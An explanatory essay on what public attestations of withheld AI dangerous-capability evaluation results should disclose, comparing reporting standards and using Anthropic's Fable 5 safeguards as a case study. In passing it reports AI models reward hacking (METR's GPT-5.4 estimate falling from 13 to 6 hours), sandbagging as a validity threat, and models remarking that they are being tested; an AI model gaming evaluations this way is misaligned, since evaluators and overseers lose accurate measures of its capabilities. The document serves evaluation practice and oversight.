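# What an attestation of undisclosed AI evaluation results must contain

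## What is an attestation of undisclosed evaluation results, and why does its wording matter?

An attestation of undisclosed evaluation results is a public statement about tests of an AI model, issued in place of the results by an outside evaluator who has seen the evidence. The tests are mostly dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by guiding a novice through making a toxin or by breaking into a computer network on its own.

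Some of these evaluations test a model's abilities. In a benchmark, the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. In a human uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help, and the evaluator compares them with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model by any means they can find. Developers also test a model's inclinations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations that measure a model's propensity to cause harm. A model can do well on these by refusing dangerous requests that it could fulfil.

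### Who runs the tests, and what they decide

AI developers test their own models. So do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have mostly let outside evaluators send prompts to a model through an API, a software interface, usually before release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began to admit a few evaluators to their offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

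A developer can use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and which protections to ship with it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, says that companies also cite results publicly to support claims about how risky a model is. Governments need the same evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Mistakes do the most harm when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because it usually cannot take them back. Lawmakers and regulators have also started to ask for outside testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using qualified external evaluators, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

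### What a test result depends on

Suppose an evaluator asks a model forty questions about pathogens and the model gets six right. Nobody can interpret that score without knowing a good deal about how the evaluator ran the test.

The first question is which copy of the model the evaluator tested. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers save copies called checkpoints along the way. An evaluator who tests the 1 March checkpoint has not tested the one the company releases on 1 April. This problem arose early, with OpenAI's GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested the model before release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a passage saying that the Center still had to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks) before anyone could reliably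 judge the launched model's risky capabilities.

Configuration means everything besides the weights that shapes a result, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation. A model may fail a question about pathogens because it does not know the answer or because its system prompt forbids the subject. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) observes that evaluators with information about the configuration can tell which. The configuration also includes the harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools, memory and retries during a task. A model may fail a hacking exercise when it can only write text, but succeed with the same weights in a harness that runs its code and returns the error messages.

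The configuration also includes any active safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitors) meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. A filter that blocks every answer mentioning anthrax will lower the score on a biology test without removing any knowledge from the model, so developers sometimes give evaluators access to a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse requests.

Elicitation means drawing out the strongest performance a model can give. Asking each question once is weak elicitation. A stronger method, closer to what a determined criminal would do, is to ask it in a hundred different ways and keep the best answer.

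A result of six out of forty could therefore mean that the model lacked the knowledge, that the evaluator made little effort, or that a filter blocked answers and nobody tried to bypass it. McCaslin and colleagues note that even published reports may not let readers tell which. They add that reporting only results obtained with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards.

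### Why results stay private

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives three grounds for withholding material. The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department.

One reason to withhold evaluation details is that they can be hazardous. A serious test of biological knowledge may contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons, so its answer key would serve as a manual. ISED recommends describing how the evaluator built and validated such a dataset, perhaps with some invented examples, and sharing the actual items only with vetted recipients. Similarly, a full record of the jailbreaks that worked would show readers how to attack the tested models.

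Publishing test items also risks contamination, which affects the test rather than public safety. Developers train models on huge quantities of public text, so published items may end up in training data, and a later model may then score well from memory. Evaluators can add "canary strings", distinctive snippets of text that help detect such leaks, but keeping public material out of training sets remains hard. Developers can also use released items to generate similar ones for training. ISED concludes that only withholding a large share of the items reduces the risk substantially, and that evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be.

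These grounds justify hiding the test much more readily than hiding its outcome, because a score alone contains no instructions for causing harm. The exception is what McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard, where news that a particular model does well on a weapons test could draw people who would misuse it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot share everything relevant to safety because some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and laboratories said that commercially valuable information may be exactly what an outsider needs to judge the risk, and that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

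METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. This left readers in much the same position as readers of an attestation about a weapons test. This ground for secrecy is probably the hardest for outsiders to police. The reason to keep a toxin recipe private is obvious, but hardly anyone outside a company can check whether a given number would really help its rivals.

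### Three audiences

Evaluation results can be shared selectively. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should receive enough information to understand the result while the risk of misuse stays low. Trusted actors, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, because they have to fix the model.

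In an attestation, someone with privileged access reports a conclusion to people who have none, much as a financial auditor does after reading a company's private accounts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend in their standard that a developer omit hazardous details from its public report, show them to an independent third party and print that party's statement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot create well-founded trust, because many details about advanced AI are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also argue that a company's assessment of itself should not create such trust.

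How much the public then learns varies widely. For evaluations carried out inside a developer, Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure: no information, a statement that a review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. An attestation could be anything from a single sentence to many pages.

### Why the wording carries the weight

Readers of an attestation can inspect only the statement, so they can't recover details its writers leave out, such as the number of attempts the evaluator made at each question. With an ordinary report, they could look at the sample questions, notice that the evaluator made only one attempt at each, and decide that the conclusions are too strong.

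Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains the objection to this arrangement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but as far as possible should not also have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. When evaluators publish only a high-level verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether the investigation was good, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra recommends publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

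Cotra was writing about the risk of losing control of AI systems, and accepted that some redactions to protect intellectual property are unavoidable. With biological weapons, much more of the evidence has to stay hidden, so the remedy is less available, but the objection is just as strong. The remaining option is to describe the investigation itself in enough detail for a reader to judge whether it could have found the danger. Brundage and colleagues emphasize confidentiality, but they also want audit reports to set out scope, reasoning and level of assurance.

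Small differences in wording can matter, as a recent case from Anthropic shows. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's best estimate in a confidential version was slightly under two. It suspected that this figure was too high, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, which had read the confidential version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's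 early warning threshold. The public wording, which came from the developer and not from an evaluator, matched the central estimate but left readers more certain than the company was.

### A one-sentence certificate

Suppose an attestation reads, in full, "We tested Model M and found no meaningful help with biological weapons." This may be honest, but a reader cannot learn any of the following from it.

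- Which M the evaluator tested. One product name can cover several models and settings. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato confirmed in an online reply that the tested model was gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that it would have been good to specify this.
- What access the evaluator had. It may have worked with a helpful-only model, or with the public product and every filter switched on.
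- How hard the evaluator tried. An afternoon of plain questions counts as testing, and so do two months of fine-tuning by specialists.
- Which tests it ran. They might have been a multiple-choice quiz on virology or a laboratory trial with novices. Nor does "meaningful" mean much until someone fixes the score that would have counted as meaningful help.
- Whose data the conclusion rests on. Perhaps the evaluator ran everything itself. Perhaps it read the developer's results and found them plausible.
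- Who edited the text, and whether the developer could have stopped its publication.
- How long the conclusion holds. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.
- How sure the evaluator is. In an example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval running from 74 to 89 per cent. With twenty questions the interval would be far wider, and the certificate gives no hint of the number.

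Almost none of these facts would be dangerous to publish. A checkpoint's name or the number of working days, for example, would not help anyone make a pathogen. A developer might object to publishing a few of them for commercial reasons, but the safety reasons for hiding test items and jailbreaks do not apply to a description of the evaluator's own work.

Such a description can be short. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with two short notes in which the reviewers disclose that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, that their review was "relatively lightweight", and that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. They then state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not change their conclusions.

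## Which published standards say what must be disclosed?

The published standards on AI evaluation mostly cover full reports, in which a developer or evaluator presents the results. They are still relevant to attestations, because much of the information they require is about the test, not its hazardous contents. One of them, STREAM, also lets an outside party's statement replace details that a developer can't safely publish.

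### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025. The name is short for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and model reports, also known as system cards, are the documents in which developers present their safety tests of a new model. The three lead authors each built on an existing checklist for such reports, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

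- **Threat relevance (3).** The capability and the threat that the test concerns, the scores that would count as evidence for or against the capability, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring (9).** The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and the work of the human or automated graders.
- **Elicitation (3).** The model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out strong performance.
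- **Performance (3).** Summary scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- **Baselines (5).** How people did on the same test, or the reason for leaving them out and some other point of comparison.
- **Interpretation (5).** The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have overturned it, a forecast of near-term performance, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

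Some criteria are alternatives, since a test may have human graders or automated ones, so a single test normally faces at most 23.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer one for full credit. For the model version, a developer meets the minimum by stating whether any tested version was identical to the released one and which versions had their full safeguards on. If no tested version was identical, full credit also requires an estimate of how the tested versions' capabilities differ from the released model's. For score thresholds, full credit requires the developer to state the threshold, justify it, and disclose whether it was chosen before or after running the test.

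A grader awards 1 point for a satisfied criterion, 0.5 for a partly satisfied one and 0 otherwise. A half point requires a report to meet all of the criterion's minimum requirements, and a full point also requires it to meet most or all of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They include half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

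STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, although it suggests that extending it to cybersecurity and other fields would be fairly easy. Red-teaming and human uplift studies need further items, and an appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. STREAM also grades only the reporting. A developer could earn full marks for a badly flawed test if it described the test well enough for outsiders to spot the flaws, so a high score is no evidence that a model is safe.

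### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied version 1 of the standard to three reports that predate it: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write the standard, so this was not an independent trial. For most tests, two of them graded separately, and then the whole group settled the differences. They also invited the companies to object.

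Reed and colleagues took the best mark that any report earned on each of 23 criteria. By that measure, the reports at least partly satisfied 16 criteria, eight of them fully. Individual tests scored much lower. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of the results that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so these marks may not reflect more recent reports.

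In one of their cases, OpenAI ran o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from SecureBio, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59 per cent. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI's report came out. The report named the format it used but did not explain that scores in this easier format might have reached a ceiling. An attestation that reported "no improvement over the previous model on a virology test" would have been true of the first result, but readers who did not know the format could not have seen the problem.

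The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but left out any comparison with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of those comparisons used the model's score on the easier virology format but the experts' score on the harder one, so it probably overstates how well the model did relative to the experts.

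### What the attesting party must say under STREAM

STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its report without losing marks. The developer must confirm in the report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party must supply "an attestation relevant to this information". McCaslin and colleagues mark where they expect developers to need this exception, but developers can also use it elsewhere if they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest.

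The standard does not specify what the attestation must contain. One footnote calls for attestations of "elicitation rigor". Another requires only that the developer share methods of defeating safeguards with at least one third party, and does not mention a public statement. One appendix is a fill-in template for an entire report, but it has no space for the third party's words. Another appendix breaks every criterion into elements that a grader can check, but none covers who the third party was, what it read, how long it spent or whether the developer could change its text.

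This omission affects the scoring. When a developer withheld something and cited sensitivity as the reason, Reed and colleagues counted the element as met if the report included a third-party attestation. A developer that wrote "We followed best practice in elicitation" would get no credit, because even the minimum requires an account of the prompts, the sampling, the tools and the harness. But if an institute wrote "The developer followed best practice in elicitation", the same criterion could count as satisfied.

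The institute has less to gain from a favourable answer, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But its independence only makes a lie less likely. It does not improve the institute's judgment, and readers of its sentence still cannot tell what it took "best practice" to mean. This is Cotra's complaint about verdicts without evidence, and STREAM, though detailed elsewhere, does not answer it.

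The sample text that McCaslin and colleagues offer as exemplary has a similar weakness. In one passage, an imaginary developer reports that it assessed twelve threat scenarios too hazardous to describe, and that six US government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods "in detail" and confirmed its risk rating. The developer paraphrases the experts and doesn't say how many days they spent on the review or whether they could have published a dissent.

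Other examples in the same document show how much an attesting party could safely disclose. In one, the testers used 47 jailbreaks, 39 ways around content filters and 3 ways to recover knowledge that the developer had tried to remove from the model, all developed over six weeks and 240 person-hours. Another is a weapons question with the pathogen and the procedure blacked out, along with a note that the missing steps run to about 600 words and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Both examples would let an expert judge how serious the test was without helping an attacker.

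### Guidance from governments

The Canadian institute's 2026 guidance is much shorter than STREAM and applies to all evaluators. ISED proposes that they explain, at minimum, the purpose of the measurement and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation (including statistical uncertainty), and any potential conflicts of interest. The last item covers the evaluator's relationship with the developer, which STREAM does not ask about directly. ISED also wants the explanation of purpose to tell readers whether a test imitates an ordinary user or a malicious one.

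ISED would let vetted recipients see material that evaluators withhold from the public, but it does not require them to tell the public what they concluded from it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, is aimed particularly at outside evaluators. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union. The document is strongest on record-keeping. Evaluators should record the model version and the company serving it, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. They should also record whether safeguards were on or off and why, as well as any jailbreaks they tried and the effects. For each change to a prompt or setting, they should record the change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. If a model's output during a test includes a remark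 that someone seems to be testing it, they should report that next to the results.

The document covers automated tests but not red-teaming, human uplift studies, expert assessments or the interpretation of results. An evaluator who attests that a model gives no meaningful help with weapons will often rely on the excluded methods, and the attestation is itself an interpretation of results.

In the United States, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the draft NIST AI 800-2. NIST intends the practices in the draft for voluntary adoption. The international document builds on this draft and takes from it three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable across models, conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should stay under control. ISED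 describes its own proposals as consistent with the draft. It also points evaluators to a reporting template from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre behind the draft, but warns that templates must be flexible enough for very different evaluations.

CAISI is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under that name, NIST has published a further draft on measuring uplift and will take comments until 22 February 2027. The draft may cover some of what STREAM and the international document leave out.

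### OpenAI's list and Audit Cards

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) asks evaluators for a demanding list of disclosures, though OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders report on its models. Evaluators should first state whether they are estimating the most a model can do, testing its safeguards, or comparing it with other models. A test built for one of these purposes can mislead readers who take it for another. For example, using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fair but may understate what any one of them could do.

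Besides the claim, the playbook lists five things to report:

- the content of the test, in enough detail to show what skills it measures;
- the system tested, meaning the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money, with the expected cost of each success where that applies;
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the test matches the broader claim;
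- the validity checks, which look for anything that could make the score misleading, and how confirmed problems changed it.

The validity checks go further than the equivalent items in STREAM. They cover refusals, sandbagging, contamination and reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. OpenAI illustrates reward hacking with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. An attestation that gave either figure without mentioning the review would omit information a reader needs to interpret it.

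All these items are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The playbook does not specify who decides whether a concern justifies withholding an item, and it requires nothing in place of what is withheld.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of an evaluation than on its technique. It recommends reporting who the auditors are, what the evaluation covers, how they carried it out, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. McCaslin and colleagues' examples of such context include limits on computing power and on access to datasets, and safeguards such as audit trails and peer review. Most of this is harmless to publish, so these headings suit an attestation well.

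### Laboratory reports and assurance reports

Outside AI, laboratories and auditors have long written for people who did not watch them work. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, sets out the contents of a test report in its 2017 edition. Along with particulars such as a title, page identification, the names of the laboratory and the customer, and the place of testing, a report must include:

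- the method, and any additions to it, deviations from it or exclusions;
- an unambiguous identification of the item tested and, where necessary, its condition;
- the dates of the tests and of the report, and the date of receipt or sampling where this affects validity;
- the sampling plan, where relevant;
- the results, with units where appropriate;
- a statement that the results relate only to the items tested;
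- the name of the person who authorised the report;
- a clear mark on any results that came from outside providers.

The laboratory reports the measurement uncertainty where it matters to the result. It must also identify any data the customer supplied and include a disclaimer if those data could affect the validity of the results.

ISAE 3000 is closer to an attestation. Auditors use it when they give a conclusion on something other than past financial statements, such as a company's emissions figures. The report must have a title showing that it is independent, and it must identify the addressee, the subject matter, the criteria the auditor applied and the level of assurance (broadly, how much confidence the work supports). It must also describe significant inherent limitations where appropriate, warn readers if the criteria suit only a special purpose, and set out the responsibilities of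 the company and the auditor. The auditor must state that the work followed the standard and that the firm met rules on quality control, ethics and independence. The report must then give an informative summary of the work, the conclusion, and the auditor's signature, the date and a location.

Readers of such a report never see the auditor's working papers. ISAE 3000 partly compensates for this by requiring an auditor who cannot obtain important evidence to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. An auditor also should not accept the work unless the intended readers will have access to the criteria. For a weapons evaluation, that would mean publishing the score that would count as dangerous, even if every question stayed secret.

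### The lists compared

| Field | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | ISED | International Network | OpenAI | ISO/IEC 17025 | ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | Version, and difference from the released one | Version and settings | Version, provider and settings | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness | Unambiguous identification and condition | Identification of the subject matter |
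| Safeguards | Which were active; attempts to bypass them | No separate item | On or off, and why; jailbreaks tried | Included in the system tested | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Effort | Elicitation methods; limits on tokens and time | Test protocol | Each change tried, with its effect | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost | Method and deviations | Summary of the work |
| Scope | Threat, capability, major limitations | Purpose, context of use, caveats | What the test measures and excludes | Claim, test content, fit between them | Results relate only to items tested | Criteria and inherent limitations |
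| Uncertainty | Intervals, number of runs, disagreements | Confidence intervals | Intervals or standard errors | Validity checks | Measurement uncertainty, where relevant | Level of assurance |
| Reliance on the developer or customer | Only the developer's part in building a test | None | None | None | Customer's data marked, with a disclaimer | Responsibilities of each party |
| Independence | Affiliations of test designers and graders | Conflicts of interest | None | None | No item in the report | Statement on independence and ethics |
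| Date or expiry | Forecast for the next 3 to 6 months | None | None | None | Dates of tests and report | Date of report |

The four AI documents agree fairly well on the upper half of the table, and together they give an evaluator a good list for describing the model, the effort and the scope. They cover little of the lower half. The table omits two fields because none of the four documents has an item for them: the evaluator's access to the model and to the developer's private information, and the developer's right to edit or block the text. Evaluators address independence separately in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that SecureBio follows.

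This pattern makes sense if the standards were written for results that would be public. Readers who can see the results and the method have less need to know who edited the summary. The international document recommends careful records partly so that others can assess whether a test was fair, which they can do only if they see the records. All the other AI documents discuss withholding sensitive material from the public, but only STREAM calls for a third party to attest to the withheld material, and it doesn't specify what the attestation should contain. So the AI standards mostly assume publication. The main qualification is that the headings in *Audit Cards* would be useful whether or not the results were published.

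The two general standards also don't require the report to disclose how much control the customer had over its text, though probably for a different reason. Both require whoever issues the report to be impartial or independent, so a customer who could rewrite the findings would already be violating that requirement. AI evaluators often work under agreements that give the developer some control over publication, as METR's reviewers disclosed, so readers of an attestation can't assume that such a requirement protected the findings.

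### Can a checklist be gamed?

One objection to all these lists is that a developer can include every item and still tell readers very little. ISED raises a similar objection, warning that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

McCaslin and colleagues' first design goal was to resist superficial compliance. They cut items whose value to an outside reviewer was unclear and replaced vague questions with concrete ones. A developer can answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with almost anything, but it is harder to answer evasively when asked whether the report gives the question-writers' experience in the field, or whether someone independent checked the answer key. They also had five people score two model reports using a near-final draft of the criteria, then reworded criteria based on the feedback.

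This answer is good but incomplete. The three model reports scored poorly even though they came from well-resourced companies that were among the more open, which suggests that the criteria are hard to satisfy with generalities. But several items apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has skipped one improperly. Reed and colleagues found that grading still took some subjective judgment. STREAM also accepts, by design, a truthful and specific description of a poor test.

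The defence fails for the attestation rule, because "an attestation relevant to this information" is the kind of vague prompt that was removed from the rest of the standard. The same remedy would work here. A grader could check whether the third party states how many days it spent, whether it read transcripts of the tests or only the developer's summary of them, and whether it names the model version that produced those transcripts.

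## How is the statement tied to the exact model that was tested?

An attestation should identify the tested model precisely enough for someone to check later whether another model is the same one. A product name is not precise enough, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows.

An attestation about "Fable 5" could refer to any of several systems, because Anthropic has changed the product's safeguards without changing its name. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both products, and Anthropic withdrew both. Fable 5 came back on 1 July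 with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic also changed how blocked biology questions are handled. At launch a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says they later went to Opus 5.

API names are also unreliable because the developer can point an old name at new weights. Grace Kind, on a personal blog, accuses OpenAI of regularly swapping models without telling users, and Anthropic of silently modifying users' inputs. Users can't easily check such accusations. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a reply from a cheaper substitute would still look competent. One name can also cover several reasoning settings.

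### What to write down

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives an invented example of good practice in which a developer tested two versions of a model. "Apex 2.7-pre", timestamped 10:25:37 on 1/11/2024, was a near-final version without mitigations. "Apex 2.7-post", timestamped 12:01:20 on 15/12/2024, was the final version with mitigations and was identical to the version released on 1/20/2025.

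This identifies the model far better than "Apex 2.7", but the dates are in inconsistent formats. The second must have the day first and the third must have the month first, so the first could mean 1 November or 11 January. Those dates are ten months apart, which is a long time in the training of a model. Writing the year first and giving the time zone would fix this.

An attestation needs more than a label and a timestamp. The entries below are also invented.

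| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product and API name | Model M, called through the API as "m-large" |
| Checkpoint | Developer's label M-0412, saved 2026-04-12 at 09:30 UTC |
| Relation to the released model | Earlier than the released checkpoint, M-0503, which had three more weeks of training |
| Dates of testing | 2026-04-14 to 2026-04-29 |
| Serving | Developer's own servers, weights rounded to 8 bits |
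| Reasoning setting | High, up to 64,000 tokens |
| System prompt | Developer's standard prompt, version 7, constant throughout |
| Tools and harness | Web search and code execution; evaluator's harness, version 2.1 |
| Safeguards | Refusal training on; biology classifier, version 3, on; blocked requests go to Model L |
| Blocked attempts | 12 of 400 |
| Fingerprint of the weights | A hash or a commitment, with the name of whoever computed it |

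Most of these rows describe the configuration. The system prompt is the entry a developer is most likely to want to keep private, but giving its version number would still let someone with access check it.

### When the tested checkpoint is not the released one

If the evaluator tested an earlier checkpoint than the released one, the attestation should say so and limit its conclusion to the tested checkpoint, unless someone has estimated how much the released model differs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no well-established way to estimate this. They suggest running both versions on a benchmark on which neither scores near the maximum, or describing the training done between the two and its likely effects. They also accept a brief qualitative description.

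That seems too lenient for a weapons test. Earlier checkpoints are often less capable, as McCaslin and colleagues themselves note, so testing one tends to understate the danger of the final model. A general benchmark can also miss a relevant change. If the last three weeks of training included many biology papers, the model's knowledge of pathogens could rise while its mathematics scores stayed level. It would be more informative to run both checkpoints on a few dozen of the evaluator's own biology questions and publish the difference in scores, which would not reveal the questions. The attestation should also name whoever made the estimate, since often only the developer knows what the extra training contained.

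Helpful-only models need the same treatment, because extra training to remove refusals gives them different weights from the released model. McCaslin and colleagues point out that models with mitigations sometimes do better than models without them, possibly because the extra training damages performance. They cite an OpenAI model card with two such results on chemical and biological tests. A low score from a helpful-only model is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on what the released model can do.

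### What Fable 5's safeguards did to its scores

The attestation needs a separate entry for safeguards because they can stop the tested model from answering. In June 2026 several independent evaluators reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name.

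Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering before it reached Fable 5. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and the evaluator could either count it as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a log entry separate from the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

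When safeguards stopped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered instead, evaluators scored the results in different ways. Artificial Analysis kept the Opus 4.8 answers, roughly 8 per cent of tasks, and published a blended score. Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, separated the two groups and reported a pass rate of 22.8 per cent where Fable 5 had worked alone and 17.6 per cent where the safeguards had diverted it. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18 per cent by the first method and 94th with 55.56 per cent by the second. The gap of nearly 38 points consists of questions that Opus 4.8 got right after a classifier had stopped Fable 5, so neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows.

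Another safeguard was worse for evaluators because Anthropic had designed it to be invisible. When asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, Fable 5 would answer less well instead of refusing or handing the request to another model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that Anthropic described this safeguard only in the system card and left it out of the launch post. The card was 319 pages long, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

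*Fable 5 Considered Harmful* lists the methods in the card: modifying the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity as it runs) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training only a small number of weights). An evaluator measuring whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have recorded a poor result without being able to tell whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had weakened it.

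Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the release and apologised. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and ship them quickly with few false alarms. It called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. This lets an evaluator at least count and report the blocked attempts.

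Dangerous-capability tests consist almost entirely of the requests that classifiers screen for, so Anthropic's figures for general use understate how often its safeguards affect these tests. Goldman reports Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early finding that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. On biology and cybersecurity questions, however, Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100 per cent.

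An attestation also needs to give version numbers for the safeguards tested. Anthropic wrote in June that researchers at CAISI, the US government centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It also promised to keep refining the classifier. Since it gave no version for either set of safeguards, a reader can't tell whether the researchers' verdict applies to the classifier running today.

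Testing with the safeguards off avoids this difficulty, and it is the right approach for a claim about what the weights can do. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that such a score describes a system the public can't reach. An evaluator who can test with the safeguards both on and off should report both scores, clearly labeled.

### Fingerprinting the weights

Even a careful description of the model relies on labels that the developer chose. A cryptographic hash can tie the attestation to the weights file itself. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same string. If the attestation includes the hash of the tested weights, anyone who later has a weights file can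 hash it and check whether the strings match.

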